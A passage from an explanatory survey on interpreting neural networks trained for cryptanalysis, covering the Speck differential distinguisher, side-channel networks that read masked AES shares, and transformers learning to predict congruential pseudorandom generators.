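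The other rebuild follows the network's own structure and replaces each part with something more readable. In the first layer, many weights had equal size and opposite sign, which suggested that the layer was comparing its inputs. Each of its 32 filters sees only four bits at a time, so Benamira and colleagues could write out a truth table for each, treating any nonzero output as 1. Eight filters were always off and the other 24 computed simple formulas. They concluded that the layer calculates four quantities, along with combinations of them:

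- the difference between the left halves of the two ciphertexts
- the XOR of the left and right halves of the first ciphertext
- the same XOR for the second ciphertext
- the difference between those two XORs.

Later work on reducing the computation the network needs supports this reading. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers*, replaced the 128 weight multiplications in the first layer with four Boolean operations on 16-bit words and lost only 0.3% in accuracy. When they restricted the weights of all the convolutional layers to −1, 0 and 1, accuracy fell by 2.87%.

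For the residual blocks, Benamira and colleagues substituted a set of tables. Each table looks at a selection of the 64 bits that make up the four quantities, called a mask, and records how often every pattern of those bits occurs among real pairs. If a pattern has frequency p and the mask selects h bits, the probability that a pair with this pattern is real is

p / (p + 2⁻ʰ),

since a random pair shows any given pattern with probability 2⁻ʰ, and real and random pairs are equally common. A pattern three times as common among real pairs as among random ones therefore scores 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. About 150 masks, each selecting 16 or 18 bits, give 150 such scores, and a set of decision trees combines them into a verdict. The tables do most of the work here. Decision trees on the raw ciphertext bits reached only 76.3% at five rounds.

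This version classified 92.3% of pairs correctly at five rounds and 77.9% at six. It agreed with the network on 97.5% of pairs at five rounds and 93.1% at six. A similar replacement for a network trained on eight rounds of Simon, Speck's sister cipher, had an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with the network's 83.4%.

The paper has probably swapped the replacement's accuracy figures for real and random pairs. It reports that the five-round replacement classifies 95.5% of real pairs and 89.1% of random pairs correctly, compared with 90.4% and 95.4% for the network. With these accuracies, the two must disagree on at least 5.7% of pairs, which is inconsistent with 97.5% agreement. Swapping the replacement's two figures removes the conflict at both five and six rounds.

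A more important reservation, which Benamira and colleagues acknowledge, is that the replacement still needs the original network to choose its masks. They found the masks with attribution methods, which score each input bit by its importance to the network's output. Every entry in the tables has a plain meaning, but nobody has explained why these 150 masks are the right ones. The tables are also large. If every pattern occurs, they hold between 10 and 40 million entries, at least a hundred times the number of parameters in the network they are meant to explain.

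### What the difference table leaves out

Benamira and colleagues suggested that the network had learned something like differential-linear cryptanalysis, which starts with a fixed input difference and looks for a biased parity of output difference bits. Bao, Lu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* that this cannot explain the network's advantage over the full difference table. The bias of every such parity can be calculated from the table, so the parities add no information.

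They found the missing information in Speck's round. Call the two numbers that enter the last addition x and y. The second line of the round XORs the new left half into the rotated right half, so XORing the two halves of the ciphertext gives

left half ⊕ right half = y rotated left by 2.

Anyone can therefore recover y without the key. The other input, x, stays hidden because the last round key covers the sum.

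The four-bit addition shows why y is useful. Adding 0010 to 0100 and 0101 gave results that differ in one bit, while adding 0011 gave results that differ in all four. A difference table averages over both cases and assigns a probability of 1/2 to a carry from the lowest bit. But someone who knows y doesn't need to average. If the two x values differ in the lowest bit and the two y values agree there, the carry from that bit differs exactly when the lowest bit of y is 1.

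A classifier can use this to correct the table. The pair's probability is twice the value in the table if the observed differences are consistent with the known y, and zero otherwise. Bao and colleagues worked out similar rules for higher positions, where the differences one or two places lower sometimes determine the incoming carry. They also proposed that such a rule explains the recurring 75% in Benamira and colleagues' experiments. If the network rejects one of the four settings of two relevant bits, it will accept three quarters of random pairs with a given difference.

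Applying the rules requires the difference between the two x values, which can't be read from the ciphertexts. That difference depends on the right half's difference two rounds before the end, which has some strongly biased bits. This explains the earlier finding about round three, since differences from two rounds back are useful for predicting what enters the last addition.

Another of Gohr's tests supports this account. When the random mask M had the same 16-bit word in both halves, the network could no longer distinguish masked pairs from real ones. XORing one word into both halves has the same effect as changing the last round key, so it leaves y and every difference intact. Bao and colleagues also trained six-round networks on masked ciphertexts. When they XORed the same random word into both halves of both ciphertexts, accuracy was 79.1%, the same as with unaltered ciphertexts. When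 they used a separate random word for each half, again shared by both ciphertexts, only the differences survived and accuracy fell to 75.6%.

They then built two classifiers without a neural network. The first looks up the ciphertext difference in the full table and applies the simple carry rules. The second uses y systematically, going through every possible difference in x and weighting each one by the table for one round fewer.

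| Classifier | Five rounds | Six rounds | Seven rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference table | 91.1% | 75.8% | 59.1% |
| Difference table with simple carry rules | 92.2% | 76.6% | 59.6% |
| Masked tables and decision trees | 92.3% | 77.9% | |
| Gohr's network | 92.9% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| Averaging over the last round key, approximate table | 93.0% | 78.8% | 60.3% |
| Systematic use of y | 93.6% | 79.5% | 62.4% |

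The simple rules recover about two thirds of the network's advantage at five rounds, but only about a fifth at seven. They apply only when the difference in x is fairly predictable, and it becomes less predictable with more rounds. The systematic method beats the network at every length, which makes it the most convincing of the rebuilds. The key-averaging rebuild probably did poorly at seven rounds because its table was approximate, since Bao and colleagues got 62.4% when they tested a version of key averaging with the full table.

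Bao and colleagues also tried correcting the network's scores with the simple rules. Accuracy did not improve, and at five to seven rounds it fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the network already exploits the rules, perhaps as fully as possible. It plausibly does exploit them, but it can't be making full use of y, because the systematic method extracts more information from the same ciphertexts.

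The network still has practical advantages. On one processor thread, it classified about a million five-round pairs in 12 seconds, compared with 44 for the systematic method, and it needed about 28 MB of memory instead of 32.5 GB. Training had compressed most of the usable information in an enormous table into a small file. *Approximating neural distinguishers using differential-linear imbalance* (2024) also does without the network. It combines several differential-linear tests and gets comparable results on Speck in less time.

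### Ciphers where the answer changes

The explanation based on the last round can also be tested by changing that round. Bao and colleagues removed the final key XOR from Speck, exposing the sum as well as y. As expected, a network trained on this version did about as well as a difference table for one round fewer.

Gohr, Leander and Neumann (2022), in *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers*, proved that for a class of ciphers the network can use only differential features, and Bao and colleagues name Simon32/64 as one of them. Bao and colleagues also observe that a network for Simon can approach the accuracy of a difference table for one round fewer. This is consistent with the proof, because the ciphertexts reveal the exact difference one round earlier. Simon's round is a Feistel step, so an observer can recompute its nonlinear function for both ciphertexts and cancel it.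 If the round keys are random and independent, they hide everything else. In Speck the key prevents this cancellation, so an observer can undo only part of the final round, and y supplies that part.

Benamira and colleagues found no sign that a network trained on a miniature AES with 16-bit blocks used anything beyond the differences within pairs. On three rounds of the cipher, the network reached 61.0% accuracy and an approximate difference table reached 62.3%. The network gave similar scores to pairs with the same difference, whatever their values. On a 32-bit version, the network learned nothing significant.

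In the most instructive case, a network did better than the theory allowed. Bao and colleagues studied Speck under pairs of keys that also have a chosen difference. Two of their nine-round set-ups differed only in the difference between the last round keys, which should not have affected accuracy. Yet one network reached 77.3% and the other 75.4%, while the hand-built method for this setting reached 75.7%. The researchers traced the conditions on the key difference through the steps that generate the round keys and found that, in the better set-up, one bit of the last round key was always 1. Because that bit was constant, it did not hide the corresponding bit of the sum, which the network could then use. In the other set-up, a neighbouring key bit was 0 three quarters of the time. When they fixed it at 0 and retrained, accuracy rose almost to the level of the better set-up.

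This is a good example of a network helping researchers find a fact they had overlooked. They noticed it only because they had a precise prediction to compare with the network's 77.3% accuracy, which would otherwise have looked ordinary.

### Fourier analysis of the network's decisions

Another way to find out what a network uses is to check which parities of the input bits its output correlates with. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, any function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion. The weight of each parity is its correlation with the function. A large weight points to a specific set of input bits, so researchers don't have to guess the concept in advance.

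The carry rule for the lowest bit shows what such a parity might look like. It connects the lowest bit of y with the differences in x, y and the sum at the next position. If the difference in x there usually has the same value, the parity of the other three terms is biased. The lowest bit of y is the XOR of two ciphertext bits, the difference in y is the XOR of four others, and the difference in the sum is the XOR of two more, so the rule becomes a parity of eight of the network's 64 input bits. A carry would be hard to recognise from the list of those eight positions alone.

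Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this translation for a trained network in *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64*. They rewrote the parities with the largest weights in terms of the numbers entering and leaving the last addition. This separated the parities into traditional ones, which depend only on differences, and ones that also depend on values. Specific constraints on carries explained the parities' biases. This connects the network's measured behaviour with the rules that Bao and colleagues had derived from the cipher.

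They also trained a network in a setting based on boomerang attacks, which combine two short differential trails. They matched the ciphertext differences of the positive and negative examples, so the network could learn only from the values. This is a stricter version of Gohr's masking test, because it removes the difference as a clue during training instead of checking for other clues afterwards. The dominant parities again had a concrete source, this time in borrows, the subtraction counterpart of carries.

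### More rounds

Explaining the network has not made it much more powerful. Benamira and colleagues, like several later groups, reported better accuracy when they classified several ciphertext pairs together. Gohr, Leander and Neumann compared such results with those of an approach from Gohr's original paper and found marginal improvements at most. *Investigating and enhancing the neural distinguisher* also found that networks given several pairs relied very little on relations between pairs, so most of the benefit seems to come from having more evidence.

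In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed a general form for traditional distinguishers, the conjunctive parity form, and proved that a learner can find any distinguisher of this form in less than exponential time. Based on their analysis, they preprocessed the data to make the task simpler, which allowed networks to recognise nine rounds of Speck32/64, up from eight. They describe this as the first improvement in such networks since 2019.

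The features a network relies on most may not be the ones a cryptanalyst needs. In *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction*, Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which neural methods have covered clearly more rounds than the best comparable classical analysis. They examined a known distinguisher for 18 rounds of Speck128/128, the version with 128-bit blocks and keys. Classical analysts build it from sections of 5, 8 and 5 rounds, joined by a carefully chosen parity.

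Peyrin and colleagues trained networks on the differences after the middle eight rounds. The networks repeatedly picked out parities with much stronger correlations over those rounds than the classical choice. But when the researchers continued these parities through the last five rounds, the correlation over all 18 was considerably weaker. Training had rewarded success at the end of the middle eight rounds, and nothing in the data indicated which parities would stay strongly correlated through the last five.

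They then pushed the first layer towards using fewer bits, since parities of few bits tend to be easier to extend. The classical parity appeared among the first-layer candidates in 9 of 30 training runs. Even in those runs, the network's final decision depended more on parities that were stronger locally. So the network can sometimes produce useful candidates, but an analyst still has to recognise them.

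### Why this network could be explained

The researchers fully controlled how their data was generated. They could generate millions of labelled pairs, keep the keys, and decrypt each pair to see what it had looked like one or two rounds earlier. They could also construct pairs that shared one property but were otherwise random, as in the masking test. People who study language models can edit a prompt, but no key recovers the process that produced the text.

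The researchers also knew that a difference-only classifier, in the form of a table, reached 91.1% accuracy. Without that benchmark, the network's 92.9% would have revealed very little. The search for additional information began with the gap between the two. The benchmark is not quite perfect, since it assumes independent rounds, and it doesn't scale. A table for Speck128/128 would need 2¹²⁸ entries for each starting difference, so nobody can measure the corresponding gap there.

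Finally, the people reading the network were experts who already had suitable concepts. Bao and colleagues note that their carry rules closely match constraints that cryptanalysts had previously described in work unrelated to neural networks. The experts still had to realise that the network was combining known facts about carries with a value that the ciphertext exposes. Even with this background, the work took years, and five years after Gohr's paper, Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) still described the specific features that these networks exploit as unclear.

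The work is also incomplete by Neel Nanda's standard for an explanation, which is to know the algorithm and its intermediate results. Researchers can say what the first layer computes, what information reaches the output, and which facts about addition make that information useful. Benamira and colleagues approximate the residual blocks in between with tables. A full account would follow a carry through those blocks and identify the weights that calculate it.

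## A network that reads masked secrets from power measurements

The researchers who explained the Speck network kept every key, so they could decrypt a pair and see its earlier states. People who study networks trained on measurements from a protected chip often have no record of the new random numbers the chip generates for each encryption and then discards. In *It's Not Just a Phase*, Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) still worked out much of what three of these networks compute, and recovered information about the random numbers from the activations. They later retitled the paper *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*.

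### Leaks and masks

A chip's power use depends slightly on the values it handles, and *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* notes that its radiation does too. A secure cipher can therefore still leak its key when it runs on real hardware. Side-channel analysis is the study of such leaks, and certification laboratories use it to test chips. Analysts call the recording of one encryption a trace. They often assume that the leak grows with a byte's Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits in it. With AES, they usually look for the output of a first-round S-box, S(p ⊕ k), where p is a plaintext byte and k is a key byte. Because the S-box is invertible, this output and p together determine k.

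Designers defend against this with masking. To protect a secret bit s, the chip picks a random bit m and works with two shares, m and y = s ⊕ m, without handling s itself.

| m | y | s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each share agrees with s in two rows and disagrees in two, so its correlation with s is zero. If an analyst who knows both shares fits s by linear regression with the formula a + bm + cy, the best fit is b = c = 0 and a = 1/2, which ignores the shares. Logistic regression, a common way to train probes, also predicts 1/2 for every row. A straight line can classify three of the four rows correctly, for example with the OR rule, which predicts 1 unless both shares are 0, but no line classifies all four correctly. The shares still determine s exactly, because s = m ⊕ y in every row. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, s is the product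 of the two shares, which a weighted sum can't compute.

Masking also makes noise much more harmful. Suppose an analyst can guess each share from a measurement with 55% accuracy, which is a correlation of 0.1, and the errors are independent. By the piling-up lemma, the XOR of the two guesses has a correlation of only 0.01 with s, so it is right 50.5% of the time. The analyst would need about 10,000 traces to detect this correlation, compared with about 100 for a single share. A third share would raise the number to about a million.

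Networks have trouble with masking too. Masure, Cristiani and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Learn What You Already Know*, found that training on masked data starts with a plateau where the network does no better than chance. In a noise-free simulation, they built the rule for combining shares into the network, so it only had to learn how each share leaks. With five shares, it still needed about 4,000 passes through the data to beat chance, compared with one pass without masking. Partial progress doesn't improve the network's guesses, because even a perfectly read share reveals nothing about s if another share is unknown.

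### What a linear probe can miss

Suppose one layer of a network holds m in one unit and y in another. Together these activations determine s, but a linear probe trained to find s will do no better than if s were absent. If the next layer contains the two hidden units of the XOR network, a linear probe there can recover s perfectly as h₁ − 2h₂. So when a linear probe fails, the layer may still contain the information in pieces that the network has not yet combined.

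A non-linear probe would find s in the earlier layer, but it would also find s in the raw shares before any network had processed them, because the probe itself computes the XOR. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can succeed through its own power, whatever representation it is applied to.

Something like masking arose by accident in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue transcripts of Othello games. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found that non-linear probes could read the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the linear probes had error rates above 20%, compared with 1.7% to 4.6% for non-linear probes in the deeper layers.

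These probes looked for black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The turn changes with every move, so a disc's colour is the XOR of its ownership and the turn. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes were up to 99.5% accurate for ownership but only about 75% accurate for colour. A probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would also score about 75%, since roughly half the board is empty, averaged over a game.

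Linear probes can sometimes find XORs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that trained models often contain a direction for the XOR of two features. In the paper's toy network, reading the XOR took weights more than twice as large overall as reading one of the features, so a probe penalised for large weights would tend to find the feature instead. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that networks represent some features as linear directions but not all, and that evidence about one feature can't settle the question for another.

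### Three datasets and their jumps

Karayalçin and colleagues studied networks trained on three public datasets of masked AES-128. Only CHES_CTF contains power measurements. The other two record electromagnetic emissions.

| | CHES_CTF | ESHARD | ASCAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training traces | 30,000 | 90,000 | 200,000 |
| Network | 4 layers of 40 units | 4 layers of 40 units | 6 layers of 100 units |
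| Quantity to predict | Hamming weight of the S-box output | Hamming weight of the S-box output | S-box output itself, one of 256 values |
| Jumps in performance | Epochs 15 to 40 and 70 to 85 | Epoch 4 | Epochs 8 to 12, then a small rise until 25 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The performance measure, perceived information, estimates how many bits the network's output reveals about the correct answer. It rises above zero when the network starts predicting better than chance on new traces.

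The researchers assumed that the network had already succeeded and that they knew the key byte. They therefore knew the correct S-box output for every trace, but not the masks. An earlier paper, *I Know What Your Layers Did* (Perin, Karayalçin and colleagues, 2026), measured which masks each layer of a network processes, but its method requires knowing the masks. Without the masks, the researchers could not edit a trace to change one share without changing the other, so they started from the outputs. After each jump, they averaged the network's output scores for each class of traces and checked which classes it had learned to separate.

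On CHES_CTF, the network could distinguish high Hamming weights from low ones after the first jump, and even weights from odd ones after the second. The researchers plotted the first layer's activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Traces with high weights lay along one diagonal and traces with low weights along the other. After the second jump, traces with even and odd weights formed a checkerboard with about nine alternations.

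Both patterns make sense if each of the two directions tracks the Hamming weight of one share. Call these weights a and b. For random bytes with these weights, the XOR contains on average

4 − (a − 4)(b − 4)/4

ones. Shares with weights 2 and 2 give an average of 3, and shares with weights 2 and 6 give an average of 5. The product has reappeared. Neither weight predicts anything by itself, but the XOR has few ones when both weights lie on the same side of 4 and many when they lie on opposite sides, which produces the diagonals.

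The checkerboard follows from parity. XOR removes two ones from the total wherever both shares have a 1, so the weight of the result is even exactly when a + b is even. A byte has nine possible weights, from 0 to 8, which matches the number of alternations.

Telling high weights from low ones requires only a rough estimate of a and b, but the parity changes whenever either changes by one. This is probably why the CHES_CTF network learned parity later. The ESHARD network also learned to tell high weights from low ones, in its only jump, but never learned parity.

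### Recovering the masks

If the two directions encode a and b, fixing one at the value for weight 0 should make the network output the weight of the other share, because XORing a byte with zero leaves it unchanged. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For every trace, they set one principal component to −20, near a corner of the grid, and ran the rest of the network.

The network mostly predicts weights of 3, 4 or 5, so they ranked the traces by how strongly the output favoured high weights over low ones, rather than using its predictions directly. They then assigned weights in the proportions expected for random bytes, giving the lowest-ranked 1/256 of traces a weight of 0, the next 8/256 a weight of 1, and so on up to 8. With 10,000 traces, about 39 get weight 0 and 312 get weight 1. Patching the other component gives the weight of the other share.

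For CHES_CTF and ESHARD, they therefore recovered only the Hamming weight of each share, which carries about 2.5 of the byte's 8 bits of information.

They checked the recovered values by calculating a signal-to-noise ratio at each point of the trace. The ratio compares how much the measurement varies with the recovered value to how much it varies otherwise. It spiked for one set of values where the chip loads the mask and prepares for encryption, and for the other set later, when the chip handles the masked S-box output. The locations of the spikes also showed which share each set represented.

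Some spikes were to be expected, since the recovered values are calculated from the same traces. It is more informative that the two patches pointed to separate moments, in the order that a masked encryption would produce. On ESHARD, the researchers also compared the recovered weights with the actual masks, and the plotted distributions matched closely. But the ranking guarantees the right overall proportion of each weight, so the evidence has to come from where the traces with each weight lie in the plot. The first version of the paper does not report how often the recovered weight is correct for an individual trace.

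Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching a subspace of activations can change the output as expected and still mislead researchers about which feature the subspace represents. The timing of the spikes partly protects against this because it connects the patched directions to physical events outside the network.

Masure and colleagues point out that XORing the same constant into both shares leaves the secret unchanged, so training on the secret alone can't determine each share completely. For example, flipping every bit of both shares changes their weights from a and b to 8 − a and 8 − b. We therefore can't tell from the network's outputs which end of a direction stands for weight 0.

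### Four bits in ASCAD

Karayalçin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each bit of the S-box's input and output, and found that the network had mainly learned the two lowest bits of each. Probes for the other bits reached only about 55% accuracy. The ASCAD chip does not leak in proportion to the Hamming weight of the whole byte. The input bits became readable during the jump between epochs 8 and 12, and the output bits during the slower rise that followed.

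These four bits divide the possible S-box outputs into 16 groups. A linear probe on the final layer identified the correct group 64% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The researchers then replaced the network's prediction with the probe's, spreading the probability for each group evenly over the values in it. This prediction had a perceived information of 2.47 bits, against 2.58 for the network's own, so the four bits account for nearly everything the network had learned. A linear probe works here because the network has already combined the shares by the final layer.

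The researchers had less success with the masks. The principal components again formed a grid, but it was 3 × 3 instead of the 4 × 4 that two-bit shares should produce, because two of the four values leak almost identically. Patching this grid in the second layer did not work, but patching a similar structure in the first layer changed the outputs. The recovered values had much lower signal-to-noise ratios than the true shares, and for some shares they fell into two or three classes instead of four. The shares recovered for the input bits did not combine to give the correct answer. Karayalçin and colleagues describe the result as a reasonable clustering that needs more processing.

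### How close this comes to a language model

In some ways, this task is more realistic than explaining the Speck network. The traces are long and noisy, only a small part of each one is relevant, and a successful network may do only slightly better than chance on a single trace. The researchers also had to work without access to the masks.

They did, however, know what kind of values to expect. The AES standard defines the S-box output, and the masking scheme specifies that two shares combine by XOR. They knew beforehand that ESHARD leaks Hamming weights and strongly suspected that CHES_CTF does too. So although they didn't know each trace's masks, they had a short list of things the two directions could mean, which nobody has for a language model.

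The small number of relevant values also helped. The structure appeared within the first four principal components, though the researchers say that finding the right ones can take manual effort. A language model handles far more features at once, and we have no reason to expect its top few components to isolate the features behind a given answer. The jumps may also be harder to use, because a model that learns thousands of things at different times could improve smoothly overall.

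The method's results also depend on the network and data. Sips (2025) applied most of the method to a convolutional network and a smaller MLP in *Mechanistic Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Attacks*, a bachelor's thesis that Karayalçin co-supervised. Sips used a narrower selection of points from ASCAD traces. Probes for the two lowest input bits reached only about 60%, and the clusters were less distinct. Sips did not try patching, so it is unclear whether either network used the structures in the plots.

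Starting from the outputs could still be useful for language models, because it doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. Researchers can ask which cases a model has just learned to separate and then look for directions that separate them. But someone has to recognise the pattern. Researchers could interpret a checkerboard with nine alternations only because they knew that a byte has nine possible Hamming weights.

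## Training networks to predict pseudorandom generators and ciphers

The networks trained on power measurements could use values that the chip leaked from the middle of its calculation. Without a leak, a network can learn only from inputs and outputs. Ronald Rivest compared this kind of learning with codebreaking in an invited talk at the 1991 Asiacrypt conference. A cipher is a family of functions, and the cryptanalyst tries to work out from examples which one the key has selected. A learning program also uses examples to identify an unknown function among those its parameters can express. *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (Bellini, Hambitzer and Rossi, 2022) cites the talk for the similarity between recovering a cipher's secret and finding a network's unknown weights.

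How well a network can learn to predict a generator or cipher depends heavily on the function. In 2017 Sam Greydanus trained a recurrent network to decrypt messages from the Enigma machine, which Allied codebreakers had broken in the Second World War. Transformers have since learned to predict small versions of commonly used random number generators. Networks have not learned to predict modern ciphers beyond the first few rounds.

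### Linear congruential generators

A pseudorandom generator turns a short starting value into a long sequence that looks random. One of the simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes

xₜ₊₁ = (a × xₜ + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 0, it produces:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
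| Number | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| In binary | 0000 | 0011 | 0010 | 1101 | 0100 | 0111 | 0110 | 0001 | 1000 |

The sequence continues with 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and 9 before returning to 0. It visits all 16 numbers, but its bits are far from random. The lowest bit alternates, the next one repeats every four steps, the third every eight and the top bit every sixteen. This happens because carries only move from lower bits to higher ones, so the low bits of each number depend only on the low bits of the previous number.

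Looking back several steps makes the pattern simpler. Taking every fourth number gives 0, 4, 8, 12, or 3, 7, 11, 15 from a different starting point. The lowest two bits stay the same, and the two higher bits repeat in a quarter as many terms as in the full sequence. In general, a jump of 2ᵏ steps fixes the lowest k bits and divides the period of each higher bit by 2ᵏ.

Anyone who knows m can do much better with algebra. Subtracting consecutive terms removes c, so x₂ − x₁ = a(x₁ − x₀) mod m. The first three numbers above give −1 = 3a mod 16, which has the single solution a = 5, and c follows. Three numbers are always enough when m is a power of two and the sequence visits every value, because the differences are then odd and have inverses. A network's success on this generator is therefore no security threat, but it is interesting because the network has to find its own method, and researchers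 know the generator well enough to recognise that method.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from linear congruential generators with many different multipliers (a) and increments (c), then tested them on values they had not seen. The model has to infer the new rule from the earlier numbers in the sequence. One layer with a single attention head can learn the task if the modulus is the same in training and testing, but the model needs at least three layers if the modulus is also new.

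In both settings, the models first learned to copy sequences that repeated within the text they could see. Much later, they quite suddenly learned to predict longer sequences, and at the same point began to succeed with unseen parameters. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. Models trained only on long sequences also generalised, so copying was not a necessary first stage.

### The algorithm inside the models

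Tao and colleagues examined the one-layer model in detail for m = 2048, where every number has 11 bits. As the model sees more of a sequence, its accuracy rises in steps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The researchers also scored each bit separately and found that bits became predictable at these positions, as expected of a model that looks back by the largest available power of two.

They then traced the method through the network:

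- The embedding, which turns each number into a list of activations, sorts numbers by their low bits. The first principal component separates odd numbers from even ones, and the next two sort them by their remainder after division by 4. The model received each number as an indivisible symbol, so it had to discover the bits during training.
- The attention head at position t looks mainly at position t − 2ᵏ, for the largest k that fits, and secondly at t − 2ᵏ⁻¹. It gives small weights to several other positions, at distances that are multiples of smaller powers of two.
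- Each unit of the MLP responds to the correct next number in a periodic pattern, with sharp peaks at regular intervals. Different units have different periods, and their contributions reinforce one another at the right answer.

Two interventions support this account. When every attention link except the strongest was removed, the model still copied the lowest k bits but could no longer predict the higher ones. Keeping the two strongest links improved the copying but did little for the higher bits, so the weaker links must carry information the model needs to predict them. At position 128, copying alone supplies seven of the eleven bits, and guessing the other four would give the right number only once in 16 attempts.

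The account of the MLP is less complete. The researchers describe how its units respond to the correct answer but don't explain how the units calculate that answer from the information attention has collected.

An unseen modulus makes the task harder because the useful digits depend on it. The model needs bits for 2048, but for 1800, which is 8 × 9 × 25, it needs remainders based on 2, 3 and 5. Tao and colleagues found that different heads in the first layer of a four-layer model specialised in different primes. When they disabled a head that grouped numbers by their remainder modulo 14, the model could no longer predict the base-7 digits for a modulus of 2352, although it still did better than chance on the base-2 and base-3 digits. For 2048, disabling the head for powers of two ruined the predictions of every digit, while disabling the head for 3, which is irrelevant to that modulus, improved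 the predictions of some digits at some positions.

The model also has to estimate the modulus. One head attends to the largest numbers so far, which is sensible because every number is smaller than the modulus. When the researchers replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1024, the model often switched to predicting numbers below 1024. Replacing other heads' outputs never had this effect.

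A rough estimate may be enough to find the exact modulus. In one example, the largest number seen was around 2033 and the model was already copying five low bits. The modulus divided by 32 must be a whole number. Since 2033/32 is about 63.5, the nearest candidate is 64, which gives a modulus of 64 × 32 = 2048. Tao and colleagues argue that the model could find the modulus this way, but say it remains unclear how it computes the higher digits.

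Splitting each number into base-256 digits allowed models to handle much larger moduli. A two-layer model predicted sequences perfectly for fixed moduli up to 2³², and a six-layer model handled unseen moduli up to 2¹⁶. The number of terms it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus m. But base 256 gives the model part of the solution when m is a power of two, because each digit is a block of eight bits. For unseen moduli that were powers of three, base 243 (3⁵) worked better. The detailed circuit analysis used moduli around 2,000, so it may not fully describe what happens at 2³².

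### Permuted generators

NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing, uses a permuted congruential generator by default. It updates a hidden number, called the state, with a linear congruential generator, then scrambles each state to produce a shorter output. In one common variant, the generator XORs the two halves of the state and rotates the result by the number of places given by the state's top few bits. For example, suppose the state is 10110110 and the top two bits set the rotation. XORing the halves gives 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. The top two bits are 10, which is binary for 2, so the generator rotates 1101 two places to the right and outputs 0111.

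Scrambling hides the short periods of the low bits because it makes every output bit depend on bits from the top of the state. The amount of rotation also changes from one output to the next. However, the designers wanted good statistical quality and did not claim cryptographic security.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models of up to about 50 million parameters on four types of generator, three permuted and one that only hides the low bits. With a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, models trained on a single type predicted new sequences almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs. A model trained on all the types exceeded 90% accuracy after 512 outputs. Its middle-layer activations separated the types, although the types were not labelled.

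For the variant in the example above, the number of outputs that a model must see before it reaches 90% accuracy grows as

½ × √m.

That is 128 outputs for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest modulus tested. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state, so if the rule still held, a model would need 2⁶³ outputs, about nine billion billion.

Classical cryptanalysis is far ahead of transformers on the 128-bit generator. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The two results are not directly comparable, because the attack requires the multiplier, which the transformers are not given, and the transformers work on generators small enough for other methods to search.

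The models could also predict sequences when most of the output was hidden. In one test, a linear congruential generator with m = 2¹⁶ released only the top bit of each number, and a model still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. There are 2¹⁴ suitable multipliers, 2¹⁵ increments and 2¹⁶ starting values, so 45 bits identify one combination. A few dozen output bits should therefore contain nearly enough information to determine the sequence. The model had 255, though it is surprising that training found a way to use them.

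Training became the obstacle as the modulus grew. For m = 2²⁰, a model starting from random weights still had only about 4% accuracy on the 640th output when it reached the limit of 75,000 training steps. Starting from a model already trained on m = 2¹⁸ avoided most of the delay. Mixing in a small share of easier sequences, starting at 1% and shrinking to zero, helped further. Tao and Barkeshli found that the embedding settles first during training and that its structure stays the same across moduli, which may explain why starting from a trained model helps so much.

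That structure reflects the rotation. The embedding's first principal component corresponds to how many zeros a number has in binary, and the second to how many runs of consecutive zeros it has. Rotation changes neither count if the number's two ends are treated as joined. For example, 00010111 and 10001011 both have four zeros in two runs. Eight-bit numbers form 36 classes under rotation, and the two components separate them into only 18 clusters, so the components capture much of the symmetry but not all.

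The embedding is only the first step of the calculation. Tao and Barkeshli also found attention patterns and jumps in accuracy at powers of two, as in the simpler generators, but they did not work out which hidden regularities the model uses, and they left a full account of the mechanism to future work. Nobody has yet explained how these models undo the XOR and the rotation, the parts that most resemble a cipher.

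### Where learning from examples fails

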